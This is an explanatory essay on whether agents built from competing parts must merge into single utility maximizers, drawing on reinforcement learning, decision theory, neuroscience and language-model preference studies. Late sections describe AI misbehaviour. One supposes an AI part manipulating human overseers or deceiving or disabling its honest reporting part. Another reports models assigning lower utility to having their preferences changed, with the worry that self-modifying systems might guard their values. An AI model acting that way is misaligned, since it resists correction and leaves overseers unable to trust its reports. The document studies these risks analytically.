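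An arbiter that ignored the size of each part's values would avoid this problem, but it would have others. In 2006 Sooraj Bhat and colleagues applied a theorem about voting, based on the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow, to the parts of an agent. With three or more actions to choose from, no arbiter can handle every possible set of parts and also satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every part prefers one action, the agent takes it.
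- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one part's values by a constant makes no difference.
- No part always gets its way.

Simpkins and Isbell relax the last condition by giving the arbiter a reward of its own. The arbiter learns which part to put in charge in each situation, such as the wolf part when the wolf is close. Multiplying the wolf part's rewards by ten made no difference to the rabbit's score. But the arbiter can choose only an action that one of the parts rates highest, so it would miss a compromise like the one worth 1.6.

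The arbiter also needs a measure of how well the rabbit is doing overall. Simpkins and Isbell wrote this measure themselves, giving the arbiter a reward of 1 for finding food, 0.5 for each step on which the rabbit survived without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. So although the rabbit has several learners with different rewards, the arbiter that decides between them is trained to maximise a single quantity.

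### Whether a single reward is enough

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that all the abilities associated with intelligence could arise from maximising a scalar reward, which is a single number at each moment. They argued that this number could represent a weighted combination of objectives. If they are right, an animal does not need more than one learner just because it has many needs.

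Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted sum can rule out good compromises. Suppose an animal can choose a way of life that brings 10 units of food and no safety, 10 units of safety and no food, or 4 units of each. If the weights add up to 1, the third option always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the third option best, although it may be the only one on which the animal could live.

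But a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the animal's reward depends on the need it meets least well, the third option scores 4 and the others score nothing. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also uses an agent that maximises one total of future rewards, and draws on theories that derive reward from the need to keep internal states within a narrow range. The weight of each need can change with circumstances, as Hamidi and Deacon accept, provided the agent treats those circumstances as part of its situation.

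Hamidi and Deacon credit Michael Bowling and colleagues with establishing in 2023 exactly which preferences a scalar reward can represent. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, and its preferences must not be circular. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not reverse its preference between them, and small changes in probability must not suddenly change what it prefers. It must also treat delay consistently.

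An animal that refused any added risk of death, however much food it could gain, would violate the condition about small changes in probability. Vamplew and colleagues likewise point out that no scalar can represent some strict orders of priority, in which one objective always comes first. Real animals usually accept some risk to eat, so it isn't clear how often this matters.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution fails the first condition, because there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. This may be a good reason not to describe evolution as maximising one thing, but it has little bearing on whether a single grasshopper can rank its own needs.

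Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent receiving a separate reward for each objective can learn about objectives that don't matter to it yet, and then adapt almost immediately when its goals change. For example, an animal that isn't thirsty could still learn where the water is. An agent that receives only the combined reward can't easily do this.

Separate rewards don't require separate agents. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split a single agent's reward into meaningful types so people can see the trade-offs behind its actions. The types still add up to one reward. Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2022 proof by Miura that rewards with several components can express more than scalar rewards, but one planner could use all the components.

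Vamplew and colleagues' best argument for separate parts may be that needs have different time scales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They conclude that no single reward could combine the two. That seems too strong, because one formula could make pain more urgent than hunger. But the parts' values add up to the value of their combined reward only if all the parts discount the future at the same rate, as Laroche and colleagues assume. If the part for pain discounted more steeply than the part for hunger, the agent could be a coalition, like an animal that simply averaged the values of Masset's dopamine neurons. This could happen even if each part correctly predicted what the whole agent would do.

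## Whether a coalition must turn into a single maximizer

A divided learner may do well early in life and still be unstable. If its parts lose out by working against each other, they would all gain by settling on one set of values, and a coalition that could reorganise itself would become a maximizer. Much of the recent debate about this comes from AI safety research, but the arguments apply to any agent with several parts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that AI safety research often assumes that a utility function describes human preferences well.

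### Paying to end up where you started

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximize expected utility exactly when her preferences satisfy the four axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These axioms match the first four of Bowling and colleagues' conditions for a scalar reward. Completeness and independence matter most here. Completeness means that, given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third option into both doesn't change her preference.

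The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an attractive reason is that anyone who violates the axioms will make plainly bad choices in some series of decisions. This is the coherence argument. A series of trades that exploits such a violation is called a money pump.

A person whose preferences reverse can be caught in a money pump. Suppose the woman with the thesis discounts hyperbolically, with k at 1 per day, and owns a voucher that pays 40 in seven days. A trader offers to exchange it for one that pays 100 in nine days, for a fee of 1. The vouchers are worth 5 and 10 to her, so she pays. The trader waits a week, until the smaller voucher is worth 40 to her and the larger one 33.3. He then offers to swap them back for another 1, and she pays again. She has her original voucher back but has lost 2, which leaves her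 worse off by the standards of both her earlier and her later self.

If she had foreseen this, she would have refused the first trade, keeping her money but missing the larger reward that her earlier self would have paid to secure. Foresight protects her from the trader without giving her a single set of preferences.

AI researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing strategies that do worse than an available alternative. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive. Bales also criticizes the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and recommends modeling advanced AI in several ways.

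### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) describes an agent that is hard to exploit but has no utility function. Suppose, for example, that two people are choosing a pizza together. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change. They will swap plain cheese for pepperoni, and pepperoni for a pizza with both toppings, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. No series of trades can lead them back to a pizza they gave up, because every trade they accept makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

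The committee has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom, which differs from indifference and violates completeness. Thornley's test for telling the two apart is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the pepperoni lover also likes olives a little and the other member doesn't care about them. If the committee were indifferent between the original pizzas, it would prefer pepperoni with olives to mushroom. But a committee with a mushroom pizza would still refuse to swap.

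Wentworth shows that a committee of maximizers with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The same is true of preferences that depend on an agent's history. In a financial market, for example, past trades determine how wealth is divided among the traders, which affects what the market does next. Since people's choices also seem to depend on their history, Wentworth proposes that people behave approximately like a committee of maximizers.

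We may be able to represent someone's preferences as a committee's, but this doesn't show that she contains one. The veto model also fits akrasia badly. If the part of a drinker that judges she should stay sober had a veto, she would never pour the whiskey. Vetoes better explain why people stay in jobs or cities they wouldn't have chosen from scratch.

### Gaining by giving up a veto

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, persuaded by the AI researcher Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that members of such a committee can usually do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Their example uses these utilities:

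| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up his veto, they will sometimes get pepperoni or anchovy when they would otherwise have been stuck with something worse, and their combined ranking will be complete: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

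Whether both gain from giving up their vetoes depends on which swaps they are offered. Suppose that over 100 dinners, they start with a mushroom pizza 20 times and can swap it for anchovy, and start with an anchovy pizza 80 times and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, David's total is 260 and John's is 120. If both give them up, John's total rises to 260 but David's falls to 220, so David would refuse the deal.

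Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising. John gives up his veto, and a draw gives David a one-in-four chance of losing his. On average they still have anchovy 80 times, but now have pepperoni instead of mushroom 20 times. David can expect 280 and John 140, so both gain. The committee also becomes a maximizer whichever way the draw goes. If David keeps his veto, they never swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse, but a utility function can give the two equal value because no other pizza ranks between them.

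Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works in general. Whenever a gap makes it impossible to assign utilities, some randomised agreement benefits the members, so the only stable committees are those that act like a single maximizer. They present the argument as a sketch and discuss several assumptions behind it:

- The members agree about which offers are likely. If they disagree, no probabilities may suit them both, though they could also bet against each other.
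- They look ahead when they sign the contract, but judge each trade only by the pizza it brings. This makes most sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets their preferences in advance.
- The value of each pizza to them stays the same. If mushroom pizzas are useful only because vegetarians will trade for them, the contract has to allow for news about vegetarians.
- Bargaining doesn't break down over which of the possible contracts to sign.

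The contract also has to be binding, because once David and John have made the draw, one of them will wish they hadn't. If David keeps his veto, John's total falls to 100, below the 120 he had at the start. If David loses it, his own total falls from 260 to 220.

Most economists think that no single utility function describes a typical market, which gives some reason to doubt that a coalition must turn into a single maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if these economists are right, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. If such gains remain unclaimed, that would suggest either that contracts are costly to arrange or that the model leaves something out.

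### Avoiding losses without merging

Thornley thinks an agent can avoid losses and keep its preferential gaps. Suppose a woman has such a gap between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She can't rank them, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't make her prefer it. If she swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, she has lost a dollar. She can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and keep the album, which is no sacrifice because she doesn't prefer the egg.

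A similar policy works for the pizzas. An agent who knows that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni should not stay with mushroom, because pepperoni is better than mushroom by every standard she has. She can take the first swap without deciding whether she prefers pepperoni to anchovy. If she doesn't know about the later offer, she may miss out, but she won't notice the loss and so has no reason to change her preferences.

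This reply works better for one person with incomplete preferences than for a committee. After the first swap, Thornley's policy allows the single person to stop at anchovy. But John likes anchovy less than the mushroom pizza he gave up, so he would want David to promise to go on to pepperoni. Separate parties who adopt the policy are therefore making a contract.

Wentworth objects that in real life nobody knows which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a gamble. However, philosophers disagree about how someone with preferential gaps should rank gambles. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances of slightly better prizes, so it seems she must prefer it. But whichever way the coin fell, she doesn't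 prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should still prefer the left box.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) identifies a further problem with incomplete preferences, which may make them awkward to reason with even if traders can't exploit them. It seems plausible that someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one of the first gamble's possible prizes to at least one of the second's. The paper proves that, over a wide enough range of options, nobody with incomplete preferences can satisfy both this principle and independence.

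In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns Thornley's idea into a formal rule. At each step, the agent may choose any plan that is acceptable to her now, unless she earlier preferred another of these plans to it. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and that she never has to act against a preference.

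Wentworth replied that this only moves the merger to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that favour it. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. After it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it may go to the water next time. Petersen also considers an agent who meets options she had never thought of. Her earlier choices can settle some later ones, but she will always have some options left that she can choose between arbitrarily.

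Petersen seems right that following a plan isn't the same as having a preference. An observer who saw the mule choose only once could fit a utility function to its behaviour, but one who saw it choose repeatedly, with a little more hay on some days, could find the gap.

None of this helps the woman with the vouchers much. The owner of the egg can keep to her policy without effort because it only breaks a deadlock. The woman with the vouchers needs willpower, or a rule of the kind Ainslie describes, because once the smaller voucher falls due, keeping to her plan means refusing what she now prefers.

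### Two people and ten cakes

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes the agent that would result if the members of a coalition merged. If each member and the merged agent maximize expected utility, and the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't show that the members have to merge, because it assumes that the group is a maximizer.

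AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities is often a bad deal for agents who merge. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If they have ten cakes and Alice's weight is 0.6 to Bob's 0.4, giving her everything scores 6 and an even split scores 5, so Bob gets nothing. If their weights are equal, every division scores 5, and because the merged agent can't value an even split for its own sake, the slightest extra consideration could lead it to give all the cakes to one of them.

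One reply is that Alice and Bob wouldn't mind if one of them got all the cakes. If each is equally likely to be the one who is cheaper to supply, and supplying only that person yields eleven cakes instead of ten, each can expect 5.5 cakes, compared with five from an even split. Most needs also have diminishing returns. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights favour splitting ten cakes evenly, for a total utility of 4.47, over giving all ten to one person, for a total of 3.16.

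Ngo worries more generally about trust, because Alice can exaggerate how much she wants cake, and whoever controls the merged agent can stop counting the other's interests. Exaggeration also affected Simpkins and Isbell's simulated rabbit, which neglected food when they multiplied the rewards for avoiding the wolf by ten. Some groups may also have nothing to gain from merging. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a network as a collection of subagents and proves that, under its method of combining them, some collections have no set of positive weights that makes every member better off.

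In 2025 Ngo proposed a theory of coalitional agency, in which members keep their separate values but agree on a procedure for making decisions. The procedure should make honest participation each member's best strategy, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Ngo suggests that subagents could make forecasts by betting against each other, bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its rewards, and vote on what to value. He conjectures that maximizers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this, but he describes the work as vague and tentative. One critic noted that a subagent might bid more than a plan was worth to mislead the others.

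### Keeping a fair bargain

Scott Garrabrant, whose work influenced Ngo's theory, rejects the independence axiom because it rules out some fair agreements. In his example, Alice and Bob are married and have to choose a city. Bob prefers Boston more strongly than Alice prefers Atlanta, so between those two they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since the 80 per cent chance of California already favours Bob.

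Garrabrant's rule, when the two count equally, multiplies their expected utilities. The following numbers show how it works:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 |
| California | 4 | 10 |

Without California, the product is 16 for Boston and 12 for Atlanta, so Alice and Bob prefer Boston. With an 80 per cent chance of California, Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 4.4 and Bob 8.4, a product of about 37. Boston as the fallback gives them 4 and 8.8, a product of 35.2, so they now prefer Atlanta. The same rule favours an even split of the ten cakes, because 5 × 5 is larger than the product for any other split.

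If the job falls through, a trader might expect the couple to pay a penny to switch to Boston, as a couple choosing afresh would. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they are still following the policy they chose when California was possible. Critics find it odd that a job that fell through should affect where the couple want to live. Keeping to the policy also leaves Bob with a motive to reopen the question, since he no longer has anything to gain from the agreement.

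Another objection is that the members might pick a leader at random and obey it, which would turn the coalition into a maximizer. Ngo replies that this is very inefficient, and that although countries can fall into dictatorship, dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. In the cake example, this reply depends on diminishing returns. If Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to the amount, a random leader gives each an average utility of 5, the same as an even split. If their utilities are the square root of the amount, a random leader gives each an average of 1.58, while an even split gives each 2.24.

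A single leader would usually be much worse for an animal's needs, since an animal ruled by thirst alone would starve. An addict's craving can come close to this kind of rule, but it is hard to see how it could have come from an agreement among her needs. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that single-minded maximizers may result when a coalition breaks down badly. He has also accepted that the two would become alike in the limit of perfect planning, though he places that limit far beyond human intelligence.

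### Selves that cannot sign

Ngo gives himself as an example of a coalition because he tries to respect the wishes of his younger selves, but they can't make him do so. Ainslie's successive selves can't sign binding contracts either, and a person's rule lasts only while she expects to keep it. David and John's agreement would be unreliable if it weren't binding, because the loser of the draw could reclaim his veto at the next dinner.

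The woman's selves also have less room for agreement than David and John. On a single occasion, her later self prefers the smaller voucher even after paying to get it back, so no agreement to keep the larger one would suit both selves. They can gain from cooperating only over a series of occasions. Ainslie's theory therefore predicts a partial merger, in which a person may act like a maximizer with money, where she follows a banker's rule, but remain divided about food, where exceptions are easy to find.

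A habit and a plan exist at the same time, but they can't make a binding agreement, because a habitual controller can't understand an offer or keep a promise. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about parts that can foresee trades and bind themselves, and most of the parts psychologists have identified in humans don't seem able to do both.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution could have completed people's preferences without any contract. Thornley points out that completing preferences helps a short-sighted agent only if some situations are more common than others. Suppose an animal can't rank food against water. In half of its choices, going for the water would lead to better food than the food in front of it, and in the other half, going for the food would lead to better water. If it always went for food, or always for water, it would still miss the better outcome half the time.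 To prevent these losses, natural selection would have had to make the animal look ahead, and an animal that looks ahead can avoid them without ranking food against water.

*Selection processes for subagents* suggests that if the brain's subagents, supposing it has any, became more intelligent and better at communicating, they might be able to insure one another against every possible outcome and merge in the way Wentworth and Lorell describe. Even if the subagents wanted to merge, the post doubts that the merged agent would reliably pursue what the person would want if she knew more and had thought longer. The terms would depend on how strong each subagent was when they made the bargain, so a strong craving might get more than she would have chosen to give it.

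## What human conflict shows about brain-like learners

Some AI researchers expect future systems to work rather like brains. A brain-like learner, in this sense, is an artificial system that learns during its lifetime from built-in drives or reward signals, using algorithms similar to the brain's. People learn in this way and are often at odds with themselves, so it is tempting to infer that such a machine would also end up as a coalition instead of a single maximizer. The inference works only if four things are true:

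- Human conflict comes from separate parts with values of their own.
- Learning separates the parts, so the division isn't due only to inherited hardware or limited computation.
- An artificial learner would share whatever it is about learning that divides people.
- The division would last as the system became more capable and able to change itself.

The evidence that the mind has separate parts is good in some cases and poor in others. Pigeons that keep pecking a key even though pecking loses them food seem to have two controllers that favor different actions, but people choosing between sums of money seem to use one value signal. Even the good evidence may have little bearing on machines. The pigeon's urge to peck is innate, and a robot's designers could leave it out. If people fall back on habits because planning takes too long, a machine with more computing power could plan more often.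 The inference from human conflict to brain-like learners therefore depends mainly on divisions that learning itself produces.

### One bird with two rewards

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a learner that needs more than one reward signal. A young songbird has a built-in way of judging its own song, and has to learn both how to sing and when to practise. To improve the song, its brain should give it more reward when it sings better. But a bird that sings badly needs more practice, so its reward for practising should be higher the worse it sounds.

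Suppose the bird scores its song at 2 out of 10, and an hour of foraging brings a reward of 5. If the reward for practice equals the score, practice brings 2 and the bird goes foraging. If the reward is 10 minus the score, practice brings 8 and the bird keeps practising, but it gets more reward for singing worse. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a slow learner would get almost nothing for practising, even though it should continue. Genes can't easily attach a reward to the idea of singing well, which most birds probably can't think of.

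According to Byrnes, evolution solved this by sending different signals to different brain areas. In the example, the area that controls the notes gets a signal of 2, which rises as the song improves, while the area that decides how to spend the hour gets 8. Once the song scores 9, the second area gets only 1 for practising, and the bird goes foraging.

An engineer would face the same problem, so this reason for dividing a learner applies to machines too. But the bird need not be in conflict, because one area chooses notes, the other chooses how to spend time, and together they make the bird act as if its only aim were to sing well. Separate training signals produce conflict only if the parts they train compete for the same action.

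Byrnes gives a second reason for separate training signals. He imagines redesigning a man's brain so that any bad event changes whatever in the brain led up to it. The man goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound and opens his eyes to see a huge spider running at him. He becomes less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one. To avoid this kind of wishful thinking, a brain has to train perception for accuracy instead of reward. This is a strong argument against training a whole brain on one signal, but a visual system that only predicts what is there isn't a subagent, because it has no preferences about what happens.

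In Byrnes's example of real conflict, he is out walking and comes to a narrow footbridge over a ravine. He knows that the bridge is safe, but his brainstem reacts as if it were not, and he turns back. If he could have crossed, this looks like akrasia. However, Byrnes thinks that the brainstem does little or no learning, because it calculates rewards and could otherwise learn to give itself more of them. The footbridge is therefore a case of conflict from inherited hardware, and the bird is a case of learning without much conflict, so neither supports the whole inference. A robot would hesitate at the bridge only if its designers had given it a fixed alarm about heights, though they might have good reasons to.

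### Many drives and one value signal

Byrnes has since developed a fuller account of human motivation, in which many drives feed one main value signal. The learned part of the brain, mostly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a plan to buy sweets. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors then estimate what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or a racing heart. Fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with information about the body, such as hunger or pain, into a single rating of the thought as good or bad. If the rating is good, the thought stays and can control behaviour; if it is bad, another thought replaces it.

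On this account, a hunger striker's wish to eat and her wish for freedom both come from innate drives, as hunger and sleepiness do. Byrnes rejects the view that her principles belong to the learned part of the brain and her urges to the innate part. He compares the two parts to gears in one machine. The innate part doesn't understand the world or have goals for the future, and the learned part can't sustain a thought that the innate part marks as bad.

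He then has to explain why the wish for freedom leads people to plan ways to restrain their hunger, while hunger hardly ever leads them to plan ways to restrain their wish for freedom. He argues that people strongly associate thinking about themselves with how they would look to others. Making a precommitment requires thinking about oneself, which evokes pride and other social feelings, so social drives have an advantage when people plan their future conduct. Ainslie's example of planned revenge may fit this too, since people seek revenge partly for the sake of their standing with others.

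The best argument against inferring from human conflict that a mind is a coalition is that one circuit may combine all the drives. If so, feeling torn is the experience of having two thoughts that the circuit rates about equally, and a machine built the same way would have one chooser.

But a single chooser need not be a maximizer. In Byrnes's account, the brain judges thoughts, and a person can think of the same act in different ways. Suppose a dieter values the taste of cake at 6 and breaking her diet at −8. If she thinks only of eating cake, the thought scores 6 and she starts to eat. If she thinks of breaking her diet to eat cake, the thought scores −2 and she looks for something else to do. No fixed ranking of outcomes fits both responses, though the same circuit produced them. A brain-like machine could be inconsistent in this way without containing separate parties that bargain with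 each other.

### Values that a situation switches on

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, gives learning a larger role in dividing the mind. When a baby happens to drink juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever in the baby's brain led to the drinking. This creates a small tendency to reach for juice when it is in view, which Pope and Turner call a shard. As the child learns more about the world, the shard can influence plans, such as going to the kitchen where the juice is. Other rewards create other shards, such as one for the company of friends. An adult's values are the whole collection of shards, and those active at the same time bargain over what to do.

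Turner argued in the same year that reward shapes a learner without necessarily becoming what the learner wants. This would explain why a person who knows that heroin would be intensely rewarding may not want to try it. Taking heroin would serve none of her present values, and becoming someone who wants it would conflict with several of them. The theory resembles Ainslie's account of interests, but situations activate shards, whereas an interest becomes dominant because its reward is near.

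If shard theory is right, a machine that learned from rewards in many kinds of situations would probably become divided too, even if its designers sent one reward signal to the whole system. Shard theory is therefore the most direct support for the inference from people to machines. But its account of people relied mostly on an argument about how learning ought to work, and there was little experimental evidence that human values form or bargain in this way.

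In the best-known related experiment, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied an artificial network that had learned to find cheese in simulated mazes, where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. So training on one reward had left it with two goals, and which one it followed depended on the maze. However, a single maximizer that gave weight to cheese, corners and short routes might choose similar paths.

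The term "shard" has since become less common than the idea behind it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in terms of computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the models' actions. One example, originally from Turner, is a pattern that makes a robot grab trash that appears near the centre of its view. Such a pattern gains influence if training rewards the actions it produces. This version drops the claim about bargaining. A pattern that only reacts to trash is no more an agent than a habit is, and it can't make or keep an agreement.

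### Whether a divided system would want to become whole

People work hard to remove their inner conflicts. They make rules and avoid temptations, and some take drugs that reduce their appetite, which comes close to editing the drive itself. A machine that could rewrite its own code could go much further. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that subagents gain by merging requires parts that can make binding agreements. But a planner could edit a craving without any agreement, so a machine might lose its conflicts even if its parts were too simple to bargain.

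Byrnes replies that a divided agent need not want to be unified. He would enjoy having access to AlphaZero, a chess program, and wouldn't mind that its goal of winning differed from his own. He also wouldn't change his visual system to serve his main reward signal, because he wants to see what is really there. A system can be reflectively stable, meaning that on reflection it wouldn't choose to redesign itself, even if different signals train its different parts.

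The examples support a narrower conclusion than the inference needs. AlphaZero and the visual system are useful to Byrnes because they don't compete with him for control of his body. He says he would make a few changes to his brain if he could, and he has complaints about his brainstem. A walker who could edit his fear of footbridges would probably do so and leave his eyesight alone. After such edits, a division of labour would remain, but the struggles that people call weakness of will might well disappear.

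That forecast assumes the planning side controls the editing. On Byrnes's own account of the brain, a person carries out a plan to alter the innate circuits only if those same circuits respond favorably to it. Someone with a strong craving might therefore approve a change that made the craving stronger. In people, social drives seem to have the advantage in this sort of planning, but a machine with different drives might not share that bias. The result could depend on which drive was strongest when the machine first learned to edit itself.

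Byrnes also says he would want AlphaZero to share his goals if it were an arbitrarily powerful agent pursuing goals of its own. He warns that the parts of a divided system might try to trick or hack one another. His example is an AI that designs a solar panel and reports to its human overseers. If one reward signal trains both tasks, the AI may choose its words to get the panel built, manipulating the overseers if that helps. He would therefore train the reporting part only for clear and honest communication. The two parts would then have different goals, and the designing part might have a reason to deceive or disable the reporting part.

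Byrnes thinks the danger is greatest partway through development. Early on, the planning part isn't clever enough to undermine the others. Later, with luck, it will understand why the designers divided the system and approve, as Byrnes approves of his own visual system. During the stage in between, which he calls the Fraught Valley, the planning part can interfere with the others but doesn't yet endorse the arrangement. Designers could shorten this stage by making the other parts harder to corrupt or by giving the planning part good motives sooner.

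Human conflict is a poor guide to that stage. If Byrnes is right, one part of a divided machine could deliberately feed false information to another, as a dishonest department might mislead the rest of an organisation. A person's habits can't plan to undermine their judgement, and the excuses people make for breaking their rules are mild by comparison.

### Coherent preferences in language models

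Researchers have tested large language models more than any other AI systems, but these models are not brain-like in the sense used here. They learn mainly by predicting human text, have no bodies to maintain, and usually stop changing their weights once they are in service. Tests on them can show whether training tends to produce consistent values in general, but not what a learner with hunger and fear would become.

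Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function fits such models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, to choose between pairs of outcomes. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped.

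The researchers modelled each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger language models.

Circular preferences also became rarer in larger models. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models valued gambles closer to the average of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

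This is evidence against the idea that training on varied material must leave a system with inconsistent values. It is weaker evidence that divided systems become unified, because nobody has shown that the smaller models were coalitions. The smaller models may just have been worse at interpreting the outcomes and more erratic in their answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more alike, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, the models may have learned a consistent ranking from what people write rather than by resolving inner conflicts.

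The method could also hide the kind of division that matters here, where preferences shift with the cues. If a model preferred the parrot in one presentation and something else in another, averaging would make it look almost indifferent between them. In related tests, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that models' answers to questions about cultural values were unstable when the format changed. Forcing a choice between two options may also create preferences that a model wouldn't express if it could decline to choose.

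Some of Mazeika and colleagues' own results fit a single utility function badly. They inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they note that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. They also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But they measured every delay from the same starting point, so they didn't test whether the models' preferences would reverse as the rewards came closer.

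Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially if those preferences were strong. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean present models resist such changes. But if a later system that could change itself acted on the same attitude, it might protect its existing values, including inconsistent ones, instead of resolving the inconsistencies.

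### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 6, its squared error is 16, all of it from bias. If it outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its average answer is right, but its average squared error is still 16, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

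They took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When the researchers compared answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take does not fully explain the pattern.

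The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes overall, and their mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

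Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They argue this partly because only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. That is true, but training doesn't pick a system at random. They also acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified goals. If developers rewarded the wrong thing, a capable model could pursue it consistently, and its errors would then come mostly from bias.

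These results don't conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, since a model can have stable preferences and still make erratic mistakes in a long calculation. They also aren't evidence of subagents, because a person with one goal and a shaky hand misses in a different direction each time. To find a coalition, researchers would have to look for a few recurring patterns in the variance, each serving a recognisable goal. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but this would happen whether the variance came from noise or from rival goals.

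### Motives that work everywhere

Neither study followed how a model's motives develop during reinforcement learning. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, and check it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework measures the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what will earn reward and then doing it.

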